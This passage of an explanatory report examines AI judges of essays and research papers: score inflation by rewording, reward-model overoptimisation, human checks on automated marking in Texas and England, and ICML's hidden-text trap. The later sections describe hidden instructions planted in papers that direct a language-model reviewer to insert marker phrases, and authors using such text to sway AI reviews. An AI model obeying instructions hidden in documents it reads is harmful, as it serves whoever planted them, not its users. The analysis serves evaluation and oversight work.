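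The rewritten papers did not always make the same claims as the originals. Yang and colleagues asked three people to compare 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original. By the team's own threshold, only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. The experimental set-up scored 1.93 out of 2 for similarity, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97, close to the mark for "partially different". If the rewritten claims were stronger than the evidence supports, a careful human reviewer might have lowered the rating, and the AI's bias would be larger than the rise in the score it gave.

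Claiming novelty may also raise a score. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles that British universities submitted to a national assessment of research quality. ChatGPT gave higher average scores to abstracts containing any of 282 phrases that claim novelty, and in 30 of 34 subject areas the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. Researchers with new results have more reason to claim novelty, so the phrases may not have caused the higher scores. But the rewriting experiment, which compared bolder and more cautious versions of the same papers, suggests that the wording itself has some effect.

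A proper test would cost little compared with the AI reviews. Several experts would each rate either the original or the rewritten version of each paper, but not both, and the researchers would compare the change in the experts' ratings with the change in the AI's. Until someone does this, the experiments support the claim that authors can raise AI scores without new research, but they don't show how much of the increase is undeserved.

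### Why selecting for a score weakens it

A judge that works well on ordinary papers can still be easy to exploit. Treat each score as the text's quality plus an unrelated error, as in the ceiling calculation for human marks. If both roughly follow a bell curve, the expected share of a text's lead in score that reflects a lead in quality is

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

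Suppose a judge scores a thousand papers by different authors. The papers' quality has a variance of 1, and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.5. On average, two-thirds of a high-scoring paper's lead over the mean score then comes from higher quality. Now suppose one author produces 20 versions of the same paper and submits the one with the highest score. All 20 report the same research, so their quality might have a variance of only 0.05. If the errors vary as much as before, on average only 9 percent of the winning version's lead over the mean comes from higher quality, and the rest comes from the judge's errors.

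Some of those mistakes are random and disappear when the judge rereads the paper. Others come from stable preferences for certain wording and carry over to the final decision. An author who averages several reviews of each version filters out the random mistakes and is left with versions that exploit the stable preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues used about 17 times the usual budget for one paper and gained roughly another point from an abstract that had previously yielded half a point.

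Researchers first measured this effect carefully with reward models, which developers train on people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected chatbot answers that one of the smaller models scored highly. As the selection became stronger, both models' scores rose at first, but then the large model's score levelled off and fell while the small model's score kept rising.

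For an author who picks the best of n drafts, their results fit a simple curve:

true gain = d × (a − b × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1) / n

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the text from what the writer would normally produce, and a and b depend on the judge. For a judge with a = 1 and b = 0.25, picking the best of 20 drafts gives a true gain of 0.92. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 drafts and drops to 0.38 with a million. Light selection therefore improves the text, and most people who try a few versions of a paragraph are in that part of the curve. A better judge has a higher or later peak. These experiments used another model as the "truth", so they show how an imitation diverges from its original, but not exactly when an AI judge would diverge from people.

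Later work tried combining several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, counted an answer as good only if the models broadly agreed, which nearly eliminated the fall in true quality. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that combining models helped, but some exploits still worked because all the models made the same kind of error. AI reviewers have the same weakness. Papers that Yang and colleagues optimised for one reviewer gained an average of 0.88 points with a different one, compared with 1.42 with the original. The gain was smallest, at 0.13, for papers optimised for GPT-5-mini and reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so switching to another company's reviewer can help a lot or only a little.

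### What happens to honest writers

When places are limited, an author who gets in by inflating a score takes a place from someone else. Suppose a conference accepts the quarter of papers with the highest AI scores, the scores follow a bell curve, and two equal-sized groups of authors write equally good papers. If nobody manipulates the AI judge, a paper needs to score at least 0.67 standard deviations above the average, and 25 percent of each group get in.

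Now one group learns how to raise its scores by one standard deviation. There is still room for only a quarter of the papers, so the cutoff rises to 1.26 standard deviations above the original average. About 10 percent of honest papers score that high. An inflated paper needs an honest score only 0.26 standard deviations above the original average, which about 40 percent have, so four of every five accepted papers now come from the group that inflates.

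| Who inflates | Chance for an honest paper | Chance for an inflated paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | |
| One author | 25% | 63% |
| Half the authors | 10% | 40% |
| Everybody except one author | 5% | 25% |

The last row shows why the practice could spread. Once everybody inflates, nobody gains, because each paper has the same 25 percent chance as before. But an author who stops inflating drops to 5 percent, so even people who would prefer an honest system have a strong reason to join in.

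The conference's organisers might hardly notice the manipulation. The accepted papers' honest scores averaged 1.27 standard deviations above the mean before it and 1.13 with half the authors inflating, a fall of only 11 percent. The accepted papers are still fairly good because the inflators' best work gets in first. The harm falls mainly on honest authors with good papers, and a check on the programme's average quality would not reveal it. Quality falls further if authors with weaker papers inflate more than others. They have more reason to, and abstracts were easiest to exploit for papers that the AI had clearly rejected, more than half of which gained significantly.

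For a judge that bunches its scores as tightly as GPT-4o-mini did in Huang and Zhou's test, an increase of 1.2 points would probably be more than one standard deviation. Having human reviewers and a person make the final decision would reduce the advantage, as long as these people don't simply follow the AI.

### Nonsense essays and a search for tricks

Programs that counted features of an essay were open to cruder attacks. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told writing experts how ETS's scoring program worked and invited them to fool it. The experts found it easier to get marks that were too high than marks that were too low. One wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times, and got the top mark.

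In 2014 Les Perelman, the critic of the Hewlett competition's results, and a group of students built a program that generated essays from up to three keywords. The essays were grammatical, with long words and varied sentences, but had no meaning. *Writing Instructor, Skeptical of Automated Grading, Pits Machine vs. Machine* (Kolowich, 2014) reported that one on privacy scored 5.4 out of 6 from a commercial scoring product. The essay was meant to show that the product could not tell whether a text made sense, and therefore that its agreement with human raters depended on writers trying to make sense.

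Language models are much better than those programs at following what a text says, so fooling one probably requires writing that reads well. That makes manipulation harder for a weak writer but also harder for a teacher to spot.

No More Marking's experience suggests that its AI judges are difficult to game. In *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), Christodoulou and Wheadon report that they looked for a systematic way to do it and found none. A test by an outside team with a reward for succeeding would be more convincing, but the result is plausible and consistent with the experiments on research papers. A systematic trick is one that works on any essay, like repeating a paragraph. The researchers who raised papers' scores mostly searched for wording that suited each paper, using dozens of reviews from the judge, and the study of rhetoric found no change that helped with every reviewer.

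A pupil with a laptop, a week and unlimited access to an AI judge can search for changes that raise the score, but a pupil writing by hand in class can't. How easily people can manipulate the judge therefore depends partly on the conditions in which they write, and a test on classroom essays doesn't establish how easily they could manipulate it with homework, applications or research papers.

### How writing and teaching may change

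Few researchers have studied how people's writing changes once they know that an AI will judge it. In the closest evidence, *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive or emotional, than those who expected a person. They were guessing at what an AI would score highly, and the guess may well be wrong. Writers who made the same guess could cut the humour from an application essay when keeping it would have earned a higher score.

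In research, the most likely change is that authors will become less cautious. AI reviewers lowered scores by about a third of a point when authors described the novelty of their work more modestly, and by nearly as much when authors limited their claims to the settings they had tested. Careful limits on a claim are among the most useful parts of a paper for anyone who wants to build on it. Authors have a reason to cut them if every AI review takes off points for them, and may cut them without consciously deciding to if they use an AI to prepare for submission.

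Well-funded groups could also buy a small advantage on every paper they submit, because larger searches raise scores more, though most authors can afford a dollar per abstract. But AI editing helps researchers who write in a second language and may have been losing points with human reviewers for their English, so a rule against polishing papers with AI would hurt them most.

Many teachers would welcome an AI that marks a pupil's draft and gives advice, so that the pupil can revise it and try again. This can be excellent practice, but researchers have used the same loop to exploit AI reviewers. The mark and the quality should rise together for the first few drafts. After that, the pupil may be learning what the AI rewards, and the teacher can no longer rely on a rising mark as evidence that the writing is improving.

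A school can reduce this problem by keeping practice separate from grading, as the English teacher in Singapore does when he lets Markly draft feedback but grades the final work himself. If an AI must also give the final mark, it should be a different model from the one pupils practise with and have different preferences, since a trick that works on one model often works on related ones. The school can also compare practice scores with marks from a teacher who hasn't seen them. If a class's practice scores have risen by a full grade while the teacher's marks have stayed the same, the pupils have been learning what raises the software's scores.

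## How people check and correct AI judges

People can check an AI judge by marking every text themselves, marking a random sample, taking over the cases where the AI's judgment is least certain, or re-marking a text when someone complains. These checks take very different amounts of work, and each finds errors the others miss.

### A second mark on every text

In the most thorough check, a person and an AI judge mark every essay separately, and a second person settles any large disagreement. Suppose the first person and the AI each give a badly wrong mark to one essay in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of a hundred essays, on average, they will both misjudge one essay, and just one of them will misjudge another 18. The two marks will usually be far apart on those 18 essays, so the second person can correct most of them.

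This check fails when the person and the AI make the same mistake. If both overrate long essays, their marks agree and nobody rereads the essays. The check saves human work only compared with having two human markers per essay, as the GMAT did before a program replaced one of them. A hundred essays need about 118 human readings, more than the 100 needed if one teacher marked them all.

### Marking a random sample

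Sampling is much cheaper. Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 essays and its average mark is 3.4. Teachers then mark 400 of the essays, picked at random, without seeing the AI's marks. On those 400, the AI's marks are 0.2 higher than the teachers' on average, so the school subtracts 0.2 from the overall average:

corrected average = AI average on all essays − average of (AI mark − human mark) in the sample

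The result is 3.2. A different 400 essays would have given a slightly different answer, and the standard error measures how much:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of essays in the sample)

If the differences between the AI's and the teachers' marks have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.8 / 20 = 0.04. The average mark teachers would have given all 10,000 essays is therefore very likely between 3.12 and 3.28.

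Using the AI's marks makes the estimated average more precise. If the teachers' marks have a standard deviation of 1.2, an average based only on their 400 marks would have a standard error of 0.06, and they would have to mark 900 essays to reduce it to 0.04. But if the AI is so inaccurate that the differences between its marks and the teachers' vary as much as the teachers' marks do, the school might as well ignore it and use the 400 human marks.

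Subtracting 0.2 from every mark corrects the average but not the errors in individual marks. The differences between the AI's marks and the teachers' still have a standard deviation of 0.8. If they follow a bell curve, about a third of pupils get a mark more than 0.8 away from the one a teacher would give. Part of that gap is the teacher's error, but a pupil may still get the wrong grade.

The correction can make some marks worse. Suppose 40 of the 400 essays are by English learners, and the AI marks those 0.4 too low and the other 360 about 0.27 too high. The average difference is still 0.2, and subtracting it from every mark leaves the English learners' marks 0.6 too low. A school can estimate a separate correction for them, but with only 40 essays the standard error of that correction is about 0.13, so the school should sample more of their essays.

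A sample can also miss rare faults. If one essay in a thousand contains a trick that fools the AI, a sample of 400 has a 33 percent chance of including at least one. The sample has to come from the same pupils and questions as the marks being corrected, because the AI in OpRaise's study did much better at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan. In No More Marking's projects, teachers usually make a tenth of the comparisons, and these can serve as this kind of check if the pairs are random.

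### How Texas chooses which answers people mark

Texas checks its automated scoring of test answers by taking a random sample and also searching for doubtful cases. Since December 2023, a program has scored most of the written answers in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take from third grade onwards. The results affect which courses pupils take and how the state rates their schools.

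The program's developer trains it on human-marked answers to each question, and this is the main way it differs from a chatbot. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that state officials distinguish it from ChatGPT by saying that it does not "learn" from one answer to the next, but that is also true of a chatbot if each essay is a separate request.

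In spring 2024 pupils wrote 9.7 million answers on the reading tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the program alone marked about 72 percent of them, and people marked the rest. The largest group sent to people, about 16 percent of all answers, were those where the program's confidence in its mark was low. About 10 percent were chosen at random. Others were sent because they were unusual, for example because they contained many words that were not in the program's training data. Whenever a person marked an answer, that mark became the final one.

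A formula estimates the program's confidence by predicting whether its mark will match a person's. Many of the low-confidence answers lie on the border between two marks, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The program did badly on these answers in 2024, which suggests that the formula was identifying the ones it was likely to mark wrongly. But this check can't catch a mistake the program makes with high confidence, and a successful attempt to trick the program may well produce one.

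The random sample can reveal mistakes the program made with high confidence. On short answers, the program gave the same mark as people 87.1 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 84.8 percent of the time. The comparison slightly favours the program because experts had already corrected some of the human marks used for its comparison. On essays, which receive up to 4 points for language conventions and up to 6 for ideas, the program and people gave exactly the same mark 49 to 61 percent of the time. Most disagreements were by one point, and the quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.81 and 0.92. The program's average marks were close to the human ones. The largest gap on the essays was for conventions in third grade, where the program averaged 1.39 and people 1.54.

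These figures leave out about 10 percent of the essays, which received a zero under fixed rules. The rules cover blank answers, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays copied mostly from the question or the reading passage. Most of those zeros are probably fair, but none of these essays went to a person, even in the random sample, so the sample can't show how often the rules were wrong. A pupil who unfairly received a zero had to rely on an appeal.

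### What 64,489 appeals can show

A Texas school district or parent can ask for a person to re-mark an answer. Menchaca reports that requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the new markers raised more than 13,300 scores, equal to about 21 percent of the number of requests. A computer had originally given 58 percent of the raised scores, and people had given the rest.

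Districts chose which answers to send, so the 21 percent is not the program's error rate. The state charges $50 for each review that leaves the score unchanged, which gives districts a reason to send only answers whose scores they expect to rise. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas district sent 5,420 tests in 2025 and that 35 percent came back with higher scores. That rate depends on both how well Dallas chose which tests to send and how accurately the state had scored them.

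Some scores would rise on review even if nothing had been wrong with the first mark. When two people marked the same part of an essay in the 2024 random sample, they disagreed in 26 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the question. If the second mark is as likely to be higher as lower, it will be higher for 13 to 20 percent of essays picked at random. Under the Texas rules a review can raise a score but not lower it, so harsher second marks don't offset the more generous ones. A Texas judge made a similar point in 2025 when he ruled against districts that had sued over the scoring. A changed score shows that the program and a person disagreed, but not which was right.

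The 58 percent doesn't show whether computers or people made more mistakes, because the published figures don't show whether a computer or a person first marked the answers that districts sent back. The table shows how much this missing information matters.

| Share of requests first marked by computer | Computer marks raised | Human marks raised |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 75% | 16% | 35% |

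Even the full breakdown would not settle the question, because people are the first to mark many of the hardest answers. More of their marks would be changed even if they were as good at marking as the AI.

The state's figure is also misleading as an error rate. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that rescoring changed the marks on fewer than 0.5 percent of all written answers on the reading tests. But most answers were never submitted for review, and nobody has a reason to request one when a mark is too high. To estimate the error rate, the state needs a random sample like the one from 2024, ideally with several careful human marks for each answer.

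News reports also described a different review, in which 27,200 pupils gained credit in 2026. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) explains that this review covered answers of a word or a short phrase, none of which the scoring program had marked. Experts looked for answers that deserved credit but did not fit the marking rules, such as "ferst" where the rule required "first".

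Appeals are still useful because they can correct an individual pupil's mark. One Dallas high school sent 59 pupils' tests for review in 2025, and seven of them went from failing to passing. Appeals also show where to look for a larger problem. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for review that year, and 85 percent came back with higher scores, nearly 40 percent of them by four points or more out of ten. Careful selection of which tests to send could explain many small increases, but ordinary disagreement between markers is unlikely to explain so many large ones. The natural next step would be to check a random sample of third-grade essays.

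An appeal helps a pupil only if someone files one. The principal of the Dallas school doubted that its parents, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on a second opinion, but the district took on that risk for them.

The state says that having people mark everything would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. It could spend a small part of that sum on reviewing a random sample of all marks, including those that might be too high, and then have people mark more of the answers to the questions with the most errors.

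### When the checker has already seen the AI's mark

All these checks depend on the person forming an independent opinion, which is why Texas hides the program's mark from its human markers. Suppose the teachers in the sampling example had seen the AI's marks and moved their own halfway towards them. The AI's marks would be 0.4 too high on average, but the teachers' marks would be only 0.2 lower, so the corrected average would still be 0.2 too high. The AI and the teachers would also appear to agree well, which would make the problem harder to notice.

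Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite research from other fields in which AI help improved people's judgments, and other research in which it biased them or led people to rely on it too much. They say the effects in peer review are not well understood. They describe an experiment at the ICLR 2025 conference in which 27 percent of the reviewers who received automated feedback on their reviews revised them, and the reviews became more informative. The experiment did not show reviewers a score for the papers they were reviewing.

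Few survey respondents at AAAI 2026 said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper, but people may not notice when a number has influenced them. A school could test this better by randomly showing each marker the AI's real mark, a mark two points too high, or no mark. The more the inflated mark raised the markers' own marks, the less the school could trust their checks of the AI.

Until a school has run such a test, it is safest for the person to record a mark before seeing the AI's. The person can then reconsider, and the school can still use the original mark to measure the AI's errors.

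### An experiment with the rules at ICML

Kim and colleagues tested how rules on AI use affected human reviewers at ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions. Under the strict rule, reviewers could not use a language model. Under the looser rule, they could use one to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or write the review.

For 16,877 papers, the authors had accepted the looser rule. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of them to the strict rule and compared them with the rest. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the strict rule and 26.5 percent under the looser one. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7 percent longer under the looser rule, and the people overseeing the reviews rated them slightly higher, though adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage.

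The researchers also randomly assigned a rule to reviewers who were willing to work under either one. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, the scores differed by an average of 0.002 points, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about 0.07.

This is good evidence that the choice of rule made little difference to decisions, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI use, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the strict rule said they had used a language model. Under the looser rule, 91.5 percent said they had used one, and 36.5 percent reported at least one use that the rule did not allow. The gap between the groups looked smaller when measured with a program that detects AI text, which classified 59 percent of the reviews for papers moved to the strict rule as human-written, compared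 with 37 percent for papers left under the looser one.

The comparison can reveal an effect of AI use only through reviewers who changed their behaviour because of the rule. So it would show any effect on a review's score at about 20 to 70 percent of its real size, depending on which of the two measures is closer to the truth. The experiment also did not test what would happen if reviewers could openly ask an AI for a score, since neither rule allowed that.

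### Catching reviewers with hidden text

To enforce the strict rule, the ICML organisers hid instructions in each paper, a trick authors had already used. The hidden text told a language model to include two phrases in its review, picked at random from about 170,000. If both phrases appeared in a review, somebody had almost certainly given the paper to an AI. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every match.

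The trap caught 398 reviewers who were also authors at the conference, and the organisers rejected 497 of their papers without review. But it flagged only about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the strict rule, while 22.5 percent of reviewers admitted using AI in a survey that excluded those caught. A reviewer can avoid the trap by pasting in only part of the paper or by deleting the odd phrases. The trap also works only if the model obeys hidden text. If newer models learn to ignore such text, organisers will find it harder to catch reviewers, though authors will also find it harder to cheat.

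AI-text detectors can flag more reviews, but they also wrongly flag far more. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written reviews would flag about 530 in a set of 53,000 written by people. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors, which often labeled reviews as AI-written when people had written them and then polished them with AI. Where polishing is allowed, a flag therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer broke the rules.

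Hidden text can also harm authors who did nothing wrong. NeurIPS used a similar trap in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, first recommended rejecting a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He withdrew the objection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The organisers told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who didn't ask could still have penalised one. Auer also objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, said researchers there had strongly supported it because they were tired of careless AI-written reviews.

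### Why exam rules still require a person

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow an AI to be the only marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) says this is because its rules require a human judgment and because AI marking could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* points out that the rules define an assessor as "a person", so even a perfectly accurate AI could not be the only marker. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but said that its approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The Texas system would probably break this rule, because the program alone decides most of the marks.

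In its January 2026 working paper, Ofqual says that to justify AI marking, an exam board needs evidence that the marks reflect the skill the exam is meant to test, as well as agreement with human marks. The evidence should be stronger if the AI has more influence on the result. People could mark every script a second time, mark some of them, or only monitor the statistics. Ofqual has not decided how much human involvement is enough, and it acknowledges that human checks can use up the time AI saves.

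The e-Assessment Association, a trade body, replies that human markers get tired, mark inconsistently and drift from the standard over time. It argues that the useful question is whether AI can make the whole process more accurate and fair. This is a strong argument against assuming that human marking is safer. If an AI were more accurate than a person, replacing its marks with human ones would give some pupils less accurate marks.

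There are reasons to keep a person involved even when the AI is as accurate as a person. A person can take responsibility for a mark and explain it to the pupil, whereas an AI's explanation may not describe how it reached the mark. A single AI judge can also repeat the same mistake on every script in the country. Ofqual describes qualifications as part of a social contract, under which pupils may expect a qualified person to read the work that will decide their future.

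The argument about responsibility is weak if the person only approves the AI's marks without reading the scripts. It supports having a person read the work, with the time and authority to change the mark. This costs more than simple approval, but it may be affordable for appeals and borderline grades even where it is too expensive for every script.

Ofqual also warns that examiners could lose their skill if they mark less. This would gradually weaken the other checks, because random samples, borderline reviews and appeals all need people who can still mark well without the AI. An exam board that hands most of its marking to AI should therefore keep enough experienced examiners marking whole scripts each year, even when the AI's recent results raise no concerns.
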